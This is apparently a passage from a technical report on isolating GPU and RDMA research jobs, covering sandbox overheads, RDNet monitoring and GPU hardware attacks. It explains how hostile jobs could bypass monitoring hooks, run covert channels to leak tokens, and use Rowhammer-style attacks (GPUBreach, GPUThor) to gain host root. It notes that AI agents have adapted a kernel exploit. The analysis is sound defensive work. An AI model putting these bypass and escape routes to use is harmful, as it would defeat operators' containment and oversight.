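Two jobs that share an RDMA card can interfere with each other even if neither can read the other's data. The card keeps details of its connections and memory regions in small internal caches, and a job that fills them slows down every other job on the card.

SR-IOV does not prevent one container from slowing another's network traffic, because the virtual functions share the card's physical caches. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, gave two containers separate virtual functions on an NVIDIA BlueField-3 card. One container's activity cut the other's bandwidth from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second. Wang and colleagues measured a drop from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second on a ConnectX-6 card, although the link had plenty of spare capacity.

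Linux can limit how many RDMA objects, such as queue pairs, a group of processes creates, but it does not measure how much of the card's cache they use. In one test with this limit in place, the affected job got about 65 gigabits per second, roughly 70% of its normal bandwidth. MTRDMA sets separate quotas for queue pairs and memory regions, and reduced the bandwidth loss to 0.08%.

Many operators avoid the problem by not sharing RDMA cards. On GKE clusters that use A4 or A3 Ultra machines, Google Cloud requires an RDMA job to use all of a node's GPUs and RDMA cards (*Create a custom AI-optimized GKE cluster which uses A4 or A3 Ultra*). Since 31 May 2026, Modal has required jobs that run across several nodes to use every GPU on each one (*Multi-node clusters*). But OKD, an open-source version of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, can let several pods share one RDMA device.

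Giving a job whole network cards protects it from neighbours on the same node, but the job can still attack the cards. Oracle says RDMA adds the cards to the attack surface and advises cloud operators to assume that customers will test it. A job that tampered with a card's firmware could affect whoever used the card next.

### Monitoring and restricting RDMA with RDNet

An operator may want to know which machines a job contacts over RDMA and how much data it sends. The kernel cannot supply most of this information, because transfers bypass it. *RDNet* (You, Seo and colleagues, INFOCOM 2026) presents a way to collect the information from inside the job.

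RDNet adds hooks to the standard RDMA library in each container. The hooks run a small monitoring program before and after each call the job makes to the library. The program records the job's queue pairs and memory regions, the machines it connects to, and the type and size of each transfer.

The monitoring program can also enforce rules by making a call fail or killing the process. In one demonstration, RDNet stopped a client from creating more than five queue pairs. In another, it let a client read a server's memory but not write to it. An operator could give each job a list of containers it may contact.

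RDNet's monitoring program runs in user space, within the job's own process. Similar tools usually run in the kernel, which would slow RDMA down because every transfer would have to enter and leave the kernel. On two servers with a 40-gigabit link, RDNet's program increased delays by less than 5% on average, compared with 23.3% for a version in the kernel. A single thread could make at most 1.3 million monitored calls per second, which reduced bandwidth for small messages. The test did not include GPUs or the much faster network cards that AI clusters use.

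RDNet checks each transfer in software, but only if the job uses the library that contains the hooks. It watches the job's memory from outside and kills the container if the hooks change. A seccomp filter is meant to block set-up commands that bypass the library. RDNet's designers argue that an attacker would have to write a driver for the card from scratch to bypass the library for transfers, which they call highly impractical.

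This argument is weak when the job may be hostile. The standard library and its drivers for common cards are open source, so an attacker could adapt them instead of starting from nothing. AI models that can adapt a public kernel exploit, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, could probably help adapt this code.

MTRDMA places its checks in the same library, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a job can bypass these checks. They use the kernel's limit on RDMA objects as a backstop and describe their system as a way to contain excessive resource use, not as a security boundary. RDNet is best understood the same way. It can catch a buggy script that opens thousands of connections, and it gives the operator a record of what well-behaved jobs are doing. To stop a malicious package from contacting a colleague's job, the operator needs a partition or virtual network that jobs cannot change.

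## What sandboxing costs in speed, memory and compatibility

Even if nobody ever attacks a sandbox, jobs inside it may start later, run more slowly or use more memory, and some programs stop working. Researchers notice these problems every day, and if they are too severe, people will ask to run their jobs outside the sandbox.

Overhead is the extra time or memory a job needs when it runs in a sandbox. Google Cloud measures gVisor's overhead against runc, the ordinary container runtime. If a job takes 10 seconds under runc and 13 seconds under gVisor, the overhead is 30%. Other benchmarks report lost throughput, the drop in work finished per second, which is 23% for the same job. A reader comparing two benchmarks therefore has to check which measure each one uses.

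### Where the extra time and memory go

A single overhead figure for a runtime means little, because a sandbox slows some operations a lot and others not at all.

| Part of the job | Main cost in gVisor | Main cost in a microVM |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Starting the Sentry and the Gofer | Booting a guest kernel, and pinning memory if the guest has a physical device |
| System calls | The Sentry intercepts every call | Small, because the guest's own kernel answers |
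| Files | Work in the Sentry for each operation, often followed by a host call | Requests to a virtual disk or, usually slower, a shared folder |
| Ordinary network traffic | gVisor's own network stack | A virtual network card |
| Memory | The Sentry and its records of the job | The guest's kernel and page cache, and the VMM |
| GPU work | Forwarding driver commands | Small with passthrough |

A long GPU calculation may hardly slow down in either sandbox, because the sandbox isn't involved once the GPU has its instructions. For example, multiplying two large matrices takes as long as it would outside the sandbox.

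Sandboxing is more likely to slow down a data loader, the part of a training script that reads examples and prepares them for the GPU. The loader has to find, open, read and close each file, and the sandbox adds a small delay to each of these operations regardless of the file's size. A 10 GB dataset stored as a million files of 10 KB requires opening ten thousand times as many files as the same dataset stored as 100 files of 100 MB.

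### Estimating the slowdown of a whole job

Suppose a job spends a share *f* of its native run time (its time outside the sandbox) on one kind of operation, and the sandbox makes that operation take *k* times as long. If the native run time is 1, the affected part now takes *fk* and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The job's run time relative to native is therefore:

**S = (1 − f) + fk = 1 + f(k − 1)**

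Two examples with illustrative values show how much the slowdown depends on *f*. If a sandbox triples the time file operations take (*k* = 3) and they account for 2% of a job's time (*f* = 0.02), then S = 1.04 and the job takes 4% longer. If they account for 30% of its time, the same sandbox gives S = 1.60 and the job takes 60% longer. When a sandbox slows several kinds of operation, S is 1 plus the sum of *f*(*k* − 1) for each kind.

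The formula assumes that the rest of the job waits while the slow operation finishes. Many training scripts avoid this wait by loading the next batch of data while the GPU processes the current one. Suppose the GPU takes 200 milliseconds per batch and the loader takes 60. If the sandbox triples the loader's time to 180 milliseconds, the GPU still never waits. But if the loader originally took 100 milliseconds, it would now take 300, and each batch would take 50% longer. Slower loading therefore lengthens training only when the loader takes longer per batch than the GPU.

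Faster hardware also changes *f*. A job might need 10 minutes of data preparation on the CPU and then 80 minutes of work on one GPU, so preparation is 11% of the total. With eight GPUs and perfect scaling, the GPU work takes 10 minutes and preparation is half of the total. A sandbox that makes preparation 40% slower adds about 4% to the total time on one GPU and 20% on eight.

### Start-up

Start-up delay is the same however long the job runs, so it matters most for short jobs. Alibaba's older RDMA design typically needed 390 seconds to pin a 1.6 TB guest's memory. That is 57% of the 690-second total for a five-minute test, but about 0.15% of the total for a three-day training run. A researcher fixing a bug might run the five-minute test twenty times in a day and spend more than two hours waiting for start-up.

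Most sandboxes without GPUs start in a few seconds or less. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) compared several runtimes on a physical server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. They gave each sandbox four virtual CPUs and 4 GB of memory in most tests, and averaged five runs. Both work for Edera, which sells a competing sandbox that it advertises as a faster alternative to gVisor. Their results for the other runtimes are still useful, but they had little incentive to tune those runtimes for speed.

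In *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021) timed 300 starts of each runtime on a server with two AMD EPYC 7542 processors and 256 GB of memory.

| Runtime | Moore and Zenla, 2025 | van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Docker with runc | 572 ms | About 100 ms |
| gVisor | 684 ms | About 190 ms |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms | About 600 ms |
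| Firecracker | 2,422 ms, including a container | About 350 ms, virtual machine only |

The two columns are not directly comparable. In the 2021 study, using Docker's background service added about 250 milliseconds to startup time. The three container runtimes rank in the same order in both studies, and gVisor added only about 100 milliseconds to Docker's time.

Kata's extra 1.3 seconds of startup is trivial before a five-minute test, but it would more than double the total time for a model-written script that runs for one second, and a company may run millions of those. Neither study started a guest with a GPU, so a Kata job with eight GPUs and most of a node's memory could take much longer to start than the measured times.

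A PyTorch script also has to import its packages after its container starts, and Modal points out that Python's import system depends on the file system. Importing a large library means opening many small files, which is the kind of work gVisor slows most.

Restoring a saved sandbox skips this step because the packages are already in memory. In tests that gVisor's developers published in November 2026, restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from a slow disk took 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106 in an older version. It took 71 milliseconds when the saved files were already in the host's page cache.

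### Calculation, system calls and memory

Sandboxing barely slows ordinary CPU calculation in any of these runtimes. Moore and Zenla ran a program that searches for prime numbers and measured 367.8 operations per second under Docker, 366.9 under gVisor and 366.7 under Kata. Firecracker reached only half that rate, which they attribute to the container software for Firecracker using its four virtual CPUs inefficiently. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer found almost no difference between platforms on a similar test, so the poor result probably reflects that set-up more than Firecracker itself.

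gVisor and microVMs differ most on system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* divides the resulting overhead into structural costs and implementation costs. Structural costs come from the design, such as having to intercept each call. Implementation costs come from code that is less refined than Linux's, and the developers can reduce them over time. Programs that do little work between calls slow down the most. The guide's example is Redis, a database that mostly reads a short request, looks up a value and sends it back.

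The guide's measurements are out of date. The developers ran them on small Google Cloud virtual machines with four virtual CPUs, mostly using ptrace, a slow interception method that gVisor no longer supports. Jim Junior asked about the guide in August (*Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, 2026), and Zach Koopmans replied for the project that it was about six years old and needed a refresh. The guide's explanation of the overheads is still useful, but its graphs do not show how fast gVisor is today.

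Moore and Zenla tested gVisor with Systrap, its current default, and it was still the slowest of the runtimes at system calls. Kata and Firecracker, which use virtual machines, were faster than Docker's ordinary containers. There is no obvious reason for this, so the exact ratios deserve some caution.

Compiling the Linux kernel involves computation, many system calls and many small files, much like building a research package from source. Moore and Zenla report that Edera took 5% longer than Docker to do this, and was 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. Depending on how they calculated "faster", gVisor took 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as Docker, and Kata took 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. They gave each sandbox 16 GB, all of the server's memory, so Kata's guest and the host may have been competing for it.

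gVisor normally adds no overhead to memory reads and writes once the Sentry has set up the mapping. The first use of each page is slower because the Sentry has to handle the page fault. This might explain why gVisor did noticeably worse than Docker when Moore and Zenla copied a 100 MB block, a test short enough for page faults to matter. In a training job that reuses the same buffers for days, this slowdown would occur mainly at the beginning.

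gVisor and microVMs also use memory of their own. gVisor uses a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the number of files and network connections the job has open. A microVM may store the same file data twice, because the guest and the host each have a page cache. This overhead adds up when a company runs many small sandboxes. Li and colleagues measured 94 MB per sandbox for Kata with Firecracker, so 10,000 sandboxes would need 940 GB before running any job code.

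### Files and ordinary networks

In 2021, file access was the weak point of both gVisor and Kata. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer read and wrote large files in 128 KB blocks on a fast solid-state drive, and the two runtimes reached at best half the speed of the others. Both communicated with the host over 9P, an old file-sharing protocol. Kata did about as well as an ordinary QEMU virtual machine once the researchers switched it to virtio-fs, a newer method designed for virtual machines.

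gVisor has changed too. With directfs, the Sentry opens files itself instead of asking the Gofer, and in a 2023 test Ranjan found that this made looking up a file's details more than twice as fast. Ranjan (2023), in *Rootfs Overlay*, describes another change, in which gVisor places a temporary in-memory file system over the container's own files. Programs that create many files there, such as compilers, no longer need the host for each one.

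The overlay doesn't help the example job's data loader because the dataset is in a mounted folder, and gVisor does not put an overlay on mounted folders by default. The researcher can avoid most of the problem by packing the examples into a few hundred large files and reading each from start to finish.

Large reads may now be less of a problem. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running in gVisor on Kubernetes, where gVisor added roughly 20–40% to sequential read times. It also added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which hardly mattered because the agents then waited 0.5 to 3 seconds for a model to reply. These agents called a model over the network and did not use a GPU themselves.

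Caching can make file benchmarks badly wrong. Even when a test bypasses the guest kernel's cache, the host can still serve reads from its own. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer left gVisor out of one test because all its reads came from a cache, even after they had emptied the caches of both guest and host. Jim Junior's tests showed gVisor five to six times faster than runc at file access, and Koopmans replied that something had to be wrong. Operators have reason to suspect any test in which a sandbox beats an ordinary container by a wide margin.

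For ordinary network traffic, van Rijn and Rellermeyer measured 37.3 gigabits per second without a sandbox. Docker reduced this by about 10% and QEMU by about 25%. gVisor's throughput was far lower, and its slowest tenth of replies took three to four times as long as those of other platforms. Moore and Zenla's web server test suggests that small requests are still slow under gVisor. It recorded a time of 15 milliseconds under Docker and 220 under gVisor for 10,000 requests.

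Training traffic between nodes normally uses RDMA instead, so this overhead mainly affects downloads, logging and calls to other services.

### What GPU measurements show

A sandbox can slow several GPU operations. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) lists the time to start a calculation on the GPU, to allocate and free its memory, and to create a context, which holds a program's state on the GPU. gVisor has to forward driver commands to create a context or allocate memory, but usually not to start a calculation. PyTorch reuses GPU memory it has already allocated, so most of the forwarding should happen early in a run. VG and PS tested software for sharing a GPU between containers, so their results do not show how much gVisor or Kata slows these operations.

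gVisor's website promises "near-native performance" on GPUs but gives no figures. The claim is plausible given how nvproxy works. But as of early December 2026, there appear to be no published GPU benchmarks of gVisor or Kata from 2025 or 2026, either on one node or for training across several. An operator has to rely on tests of similar systems or run new ones.

The most detailed test of a plain virtual machine is by Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*. They trained three models on a server with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, first directly on the machine and then in a KVM virtual machine with GPU passthrough. Both set-ups had 64 CPUs and 256 GB of memory. One model outlines kidney tumours in 3D scans, one finds objects in photographs and one transcribes speech.

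Training took 13% longer in the virtual machine on average. The overhead grew with the number of GPUs and reached 37% for the tumour model on all eight. That model needs a lot of data preparation on the CPU, and adding GPUs does not speed this up, as in the worked example above. The GPUs were often idle even outside the virtual machine, and the busiest workload used them only 62% of the time.

Bitchebe and Balmau attribute the delay to the overhead of virtualizing the CPU. Another possible cause is that the virtual machine read its datasets through a folder shared with the host. If the shared folder caused much of the delay, a virtual disk might have reduced it. Bitchebe and Balmau expect the overhead to be larger on newer GPUs, which follows from the formula if data preparation stays the same, but they did not test any.

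Jobs that spend nearly all their time on the GPU slow down much less. dstack, which makes software for running AI jobs, found almost no difference between a virtual machine and the physical server when it trained and ran models on one AMD MI300X GPU, with support from a GPU provider. Hivenet's *GPU VM vs bare metal* reports that eight RTX 5090 GPUs in one machine combined their results at 19.34 GB per second in a virtual machine and 19.25 outside it, a difference too small to be meaningful. Hivenet rents out such virtual machines, and its test measured only communication. Even encrypting the guest with confidential computing can add little overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 1–3% for running language models on B200 GPUs with the right configuration.

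The closest evidence for training across several nodes is Alibaba's test on 256 GPUs. RunD microVMs roughly matched ordinary containers in that test, though it used the company's own network cards.

*Sarus Suite* (2026) describes training Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 8 to 1,024 GPUs in containers for scientific computing, without a sandbox. Ordinary Podman containers were much slower than containers with the right components for the cluster's fast network, and the gap widened as the number of GPUs grew. A sandbox that prevents a job from using RDMA could therefore slow the job far more than the isolation itself would.

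### Features that gVisor lacks

A program that fails in a sandbox costs a researcher time, even if every program that works runs at full speed. Most programs work in a microVM once the guest has the right drivers. gVisor implements only part of Linux, and gVisor's *Applications* lists several gaps:

- gVisor turns off io_uring, a fast Linux interface for reading and writing files, by default and supports only its basic operations. Most programs detect this and use older calls instead.
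- A job cannot mount a disk image that uses a common Linux file system such as ext4. The operator has to mount it on the host and share the resulting folder.
- The host can limit a whole sandbox's memory and CPU time, but gVisor cannot enforce separate limits on processes inside it. A runaway data loader can starve the training process next to it.
- A job cannot use KVM, so a researcher cannot test microVMs inside gVisor.
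- gVisor supports NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, but few other specialised devices. A job written for AMD GPUs needs a different sandbox.

Engineers at Tencent warn that Python may report a different number of CPUs than the job is allowed to use. A training script that starts one data-loading process per reported CPU could then start far too many.

### Tencent's comparison of gVisor and runc

Tencent has published the largest test of gVisor's compatibility. The company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts programming tasks and learns from whether its code passes the tests. If code fails a test only because of the sandbox, the model learns from a wrong result.

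In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections of programming tasks under both gVisor and runc. AI agents examined cases where the results differed, and engineers reviewed the agents' findings and fixed gVisor.

| Collection | Cases | Passed under runc | Under gVisor before fixes | Under gVisor after fixes |
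|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten collections | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

gVisor and Linux have almost equal final totals partly because gVisor did better on some collections of tests and worse on others. Many of the tests are also unreliable. One that failed under gVisor fails about a third of the time wherever it runs, depending on the random order of the tests. gVisor's slight lead is therefore not evidence that it runs programs more correctly than Linux.

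Some failures came from mistakes in gVisor. It handled the poll system call slightly differently from Linux, which sent the terminal program tmux into an endless loop that used 96.6% of a CPU core. A file synchronisation program failed because gVisor had not implemented a call for copying part of one file to another. Tencent fixed both problems, and the gVisor project has accepted more than ten of its fixes.

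Other failures came from timing. When Tencent's engineers built an Android email app, one part of the build sometimes tried to delete a folder while another was still writing to it. This also happened in five of seven runs under runc, but gVisor's slower system calls made it more likely. Researchers may see the same effect in their own code, and the engineers recommend repeating a failed run under runc before concluding that the sandbox caused the failure.

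The comparison covers CPU code in agent training sandboxes, and Tan and colleagues explicitly exclude GPU support. It is good evidence that gVisor can run a wide range of ordinary software after some repair work, but not that a GPU training job would work, because none of the tests checked nvproxy, CUDA libraries or RDMA.

### Profilers, checkpoints and GPU drivers

Researchers use profilers to find the slow parts of a program. Linaro's *Known issues and limitations* warns that NVIDIA's Linux driver may restrict GPU profiling to processes with the administrative capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Ordinary containers normally lack it, and granting it would remove much of their isolation. The operator can instead lift this restriction for the whole node in the driver's settings. In gVisor, nvproxy must also support the profiler's commands. Passthrough makes profiling easier because the guest has its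 own driver, so the operator can allow profiling there without changing the host.

Debuggers have a similar problem because the job's processes do not appear on the host in gVisor or a microVM. An ordinary debugger therefore has to run inside the sandbox. It can use a complete Linux kernel in a microVM, but in gVisor it depends on the Sentry's version of the files and calls that describe running processes. Tencent had to add details missing from that version for diagnostic tools such as lsof.

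gVisor can save and restore a whole sandbox that uses GPUs, within limits. gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore* explains that it first runs NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool on every process that uses CUDA, then saves the rest of the sandbox. The machine restoring the sandbox must have a CPU with every feature that was enabled on the original machine, so a cluster with several generations of servers needs a common list of allowed features. cuda-checkpoint does not support Arm processors, which rules out GPU checkpoints on systems with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, such as the GB300. Jobs that use RDMA still have to save their own progress.

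GPU support in gVisor has grown since 2023, when Perot reported that the developers had tested only some PyTorch jobs on four GPU models, but it is still narrower than in an ordinary container. Google Cloud's managed service supports only CUDA programs in gVisor, so a robotics researcher whose simulator uses the GPU to render images would need another sandbox, and the service's microVMs do not support GPUs. gVisor also works only with certain driver versions, so a researcher who needs an older driver to reproduce last year's results may be unable to do so in the sandbox.

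## What GPU hardware can leak or retain between jobs

A sandbox limits what a job can ask software to do, but the job's code still runs on real hardware. Two jobs on one node share power, memory chips and parts of the processor, and a job that starts after another has finished takes over a GPU that the earlier job used. Even if the kernel, the runtime and the GPU driver all work perfectly, one job may learn something about another or change the machine for whoever uses it next. This can happen in four ways:

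- Leftover memory is data that one job wrote and nothing erased before another job could read it.
- A side channel is a physical effect of a job's work, such as its timing, power use or processor speed, from which someone outside the job can infer what it is doing.
- An induced memory error is a change to stored data that hostile code causes by using nearby memory very heavily.
- Altered firmware can keep an attacker's code on a device after the job ends, and even after a fresh installation of the host.

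### Leftover memory

Freeing memory does not erase it. Linux clears ordinary memory before giving it to another process, but GPU drivers have not always done the same. In a test from *CUDA Leaks* (2013), one process stored data in a GPU's main memory and then freed that memory. A second process allocated exactly the same amount and recovered all the data.

*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes tests by Maurice and colleagues in which one virtual machine could read data another had left on a GPU. On a physical machine, data survived a GPU reset or a soft reboot unless error-correcting memory (ECC) was on, which erased the data only as a side effect.

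A more recent flaw involved local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU chip. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that a process on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs could read data another process had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran a calculation, or 181 MB for one question to a seven-billion-parameter language model. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately. The attack worked between containers, but the attacker needed a copy of the same model. NVIDIA confirmed that its GPUs were not affected.

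AMD's remedy is a mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears the GPU's registers between processes. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, an administrator has to turn this mode on, and it slows down GPUs that would otherwise run several processes at once. An operator who installs the updated driver without turning on the mode could therefore still be exposed.

AMD has since fixed similar flaws. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* covers Linux drivers that did not sufficiently clear the GPU's main memory, although this did not affect Instinct data-centre GPUs. A bulletin from AMD (2026) describes firmware that failed to clean up registers shared between virtual machines, a flaw that did affect the Instinct MI210, MI300X and MI325X. An attacker needed administrator rights inside a virtual machine, which a hostile job would have if it took over that machine's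 kernel.

The example fine-tuning job uses all eight GPUs, so no other job can read their memory while it runs. But the model's weights may remain in that memory after the job ends. The host has to make sure they are cleared before the next job starts, because a guest that crashes may never run its own clean-up code.

### Side channels

A processor changes its clock speed as its workload changes, and Linux lets ordinary programs read the speed of each core. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can use these readings to identify the container image a victim is running. The attack took less than 40 seconds and was right more than 70% of the time, even when the victim ran inside gVisor or Firecracker.

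In those tests, the attacker was an ordinary user on the host, such as an employee of a cloud provider. gVisor and Firecracker do not expose the readings to code inside the sandbox, but Docker exposes them to its containers by default. On a node that runs both ordinary Docker containers and gVisor sandboxes, an attacker in a container might therefore be able to identify what a gVisor sandbox is running.

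The attacker learns only which image from a known list the victim is using, and gets no files or memory. That could still help someone choose a target, because Dipta and colleagues could often distinguish versions of the same image. They proposed adding random noise to the processor's activity to hide the pattern.

GPUs have their own side channels. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that recovered information about machine-learning models from activity on shared GPUs and multi-GPU systems. One cited study, *NVBleed*, concerns the links between NVIDIA GPUs, so giving each job its own GPUs may not remove every side channel within a server.

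A covert channel uses the same physical effects, but the sender and receiver cooperate. If a malicious package runs in two jobs, one with internet access and one without, the isolated copy could vary its load in a pattern that the other copy measures. Such a channel would probably be too slow to leak the weights of a large model, but it might be fast enough to leak an access token, which is only a few hundred characters long.

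### Memory errors that a job can cause

DRAM, the memory that GPUs and ordinary computers use, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program activates one row often enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and change bits that the program has no permission to write. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

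In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. They flipped eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with ECC turned off. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker steered the victim's model into a vulnerable part of memory. Flipping one bit in one weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flipping bits in less important positions made almost no difference.

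In May 2026, GPUBreach presented an attack that no longer needed a victim on the same GPU. The attack corrupts the GPU's page tables, which are stored in GPU memory. An ordinary user's program on an A6000 could then read and change everything in GPU memory, including another process's model weights.

The program could also become root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU must let the GPU write to some memory that the driver uses for messages, and Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver did not properly check the values there. By having the GPU write false values, the program could make the driver write to parts of the kernel that the GPU could not reach.

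These tests used a GPU connected directly to the host, as it would be for an ordinary container. gVisor would probably not prevent the attack, because nvproxy does not inspect the code that runs on the GPU. With passthrough, the attack corrupts a driver inside the guest, so the attacker should gain control of only the guest's kernel.

NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence. On these GPUs, ECC can correct one changed bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it may miss three or "correct" them to the wrong value. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a way to cause far more errors, which changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with ECC off.

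They then turned ECC on in an A6000 and caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. They also found a three-bit error that ECC missed, and used it to gain root access to the host while the IOMMU was on. Finding suitable errors took about four days, but the final attack took less than two minutes. A job that trains a model for several days could hide much of that search.

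There is no published Rowhammer attack on the HBM in data-centre GPUs such as the example node's B300s. GPUHammer caused no errors on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30; both GPUs use HBM. GPUThor also failed on newer workstation cards with GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that another team found most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs it tested vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

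That makes the example node a harder target than a workstation with an A6000, but it may not be immune. NVIDIA says in its Rowhammer notice that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Some HBM also has ECC built into the memory chips, which can hide single-bit errors from a researcher looking for them.

### Altered firmware

Several small processors inside a GPU run their own firmware. On NVIDIA GPUs, one of these, the GPU System Processor, starts the device and manages its resources. If a malicious job could permanently alter this firmware, the attacker's code might still be running when the next job loaded its weights.

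Ordinary containers and gVisor sandboxes reach the GPU through the host's driver, which limits what they can make the firmware do. A guest with a passed-through GPU can write directly to the device's registers, so the operator depends more on the device to reject unauthorised firmware.

In the Thunderspy attack, which GPUBreach cites, researchers were able to replace the firmware on Thunderbolt controllers, chips that connect computers to external devices, because the controllers did not verify it. They needed physical access, which a research job does not have. Thunderclap used a purpose-built malicious device to take control of a computer by DMA despite the IOMMU. A GPU or network card with altered firmware could pose a similar threat to the host.

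AMD lists a serious firmware flaw in the security processor of its Instinct MI210 and MI250 AI accelerators. The flaw could let an attacker read or write protected memory and possibly run code. AMD rates it 8.8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in September 2025. In its description, AMD does not say whether an attacker's changes could survive a restart, so the flaw is not evidence that attackers can permanently alter GPU firmware.

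### Which attacks need a shared GPU

Assigning a whole GPU to one job prevents some of these attacks but not others.

| Attack or flaw | Does it need two jobs on one GPU? | What remains if each job has its own GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory not cleared (*CUDA Leaks*) | Yes, but one can follow the other | The next job may read what the last one left |
| Local memory not cleared (LeftoverLocals) | Yes | At most, the next job may read a few megabytes from the last calculation |
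| Processor-speed fingerprinting | No, only the same host | The whole risk, unless the job also has the node to itself |
| GPUHammer's attack on a model | Yes | The job can damage only its own data in this way |
| GPUBreach and GPUThor | No | The job may still take over the system that runs its GPU driver |
| Altered firmware | No | Later jobs and the host's driver may meet a compromised device |

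### How well the defences work

Running one job per GPU is the simplest defence, and the example job already uses it, but it wastes capacity when a researcher needs only part of a GPU. MIG partitions use separate memory channels, which blocks GPUHammer's attack on a neighbouring job, but GPUBreach lists MIG's effect on its own attack as unknown.

The operator also has to clear each GPU's main memory, local memory and registers between jobs. Relying on each program to erase its own data is risky. Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that a compiler may remove the erasing instructions because the program doesn't use the cleared memory afterwards.

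Resetting a GPU stops whatever is running on it, but the older tests show that a reset may not erase its memory. A reset also leaves the device's stored firmware in place. Switching off the power erases ordinary GPU memory, but this may require shutting down the whole node.

After an uncorrectable error, an NVIDIA GPU permanently replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. GPUThor used up the spares in one part of an A6000's memory within 18 hours. Later errors there persisted through resets and reboots, and the card qualified for replacement as defective. A hostile job could therefore leave the next user with a broken GPU, even if it never read or changed anyone's data.

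ECC is still useful on cards vulnerable to GPUThor, because it corrects most errors and makes attacks slower. On an A6000, it uses about 6% of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors or replaced rows, which may indicate an attack. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops increasing after a few thousand. The GPU also replaces a row only when ECC detects an error it cannot correct, so an error that ECC misses does not trigger a replacement.

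A device verifies firmware by checking the manufacturer's digital signature before running it. This stops attackers from replacing the firmware but not from exploiting a flaw in the genuine version. Some manufacturers make the first firmware to run unchangeable, so they can't fix its flaws later. AMD plans no fix for a memory-reading flaw in the remote-management firmware of several Instinct GPUs because the affected part is locked at the factory. AMD says this firmware contains no GPU data that could leak.

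NVIDIA could also make its driver treat everything a GPU writes as hostile input. Lin and colleagues recommend this to stop an attacker who controls the GPU from taking over the kernel. It would also help against altered firmware, because the driver would no longer assume that data from the GPU was safe.

### Confidential computing protects the job from the host

Sandboxing protects the host from a hostile job, while confidential computing protects a job from a hostile host, such as a rented server whose administrator wants to copy the customer's weights. They are easy to confuse because both can use Kata Containers. An ordinary Kata guest confines its code, and a confidential one also has encrypted memory that the host can't read.

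On an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100, the processor encrypts the guest's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. The guest and the GPU also encrypt the data they exchange. Before sending any secrets, the guest's owner can ask for attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware and software that the guest started with. The owner still has to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and firmware, as well as the GPU driver in the guest.

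Suppose the example job runs in a confidential guest on a rented node. The guest passes attestation and receives the key to the base model's weights. The training script then imports a malicious package, which runs in the same guest. Encryption keeps the host's administrator out of the guest, but it doesn't stop the package from reading the decrypted weights and the service-account token and sending them over any network route the job is allowed to use.

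Attestation would not necessarily catch the package. If the package was in the approved image, the evidence would show only that the guest had started with that image. If the script downloaded it later, evidence from start-up would not cover it. Confidential computing can also make the theft harder to notice, because security software on the host can no longer inspect the guest's memory.

The guest's virtual machine boundary still protects the host, as it would without encryption. An AI developer may want both protections, because if another job escapes its sandbox and takes over the host, encrypted memory could stop the attacker from reading a colleague's confidential guest. Side channels may still leak information, and researchers have found that messages between a CPU and a GPU can reveal some of what a confidential guest is doing.

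### What confidential computing costs

*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, ISPASS 2025) examines where the extra time goes by comparing a confidential guest with an ordinary virtual machine on a server with H100 GPUs and Intel processors. The results therefore show the overhead that encryption and related protections add to that of passthrough.

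They divide a program's total time, *P*, into four parts. In simplified form:

**P = (1 − α)M + L + Σ(1 − βᵢ)Kᵢ + O**

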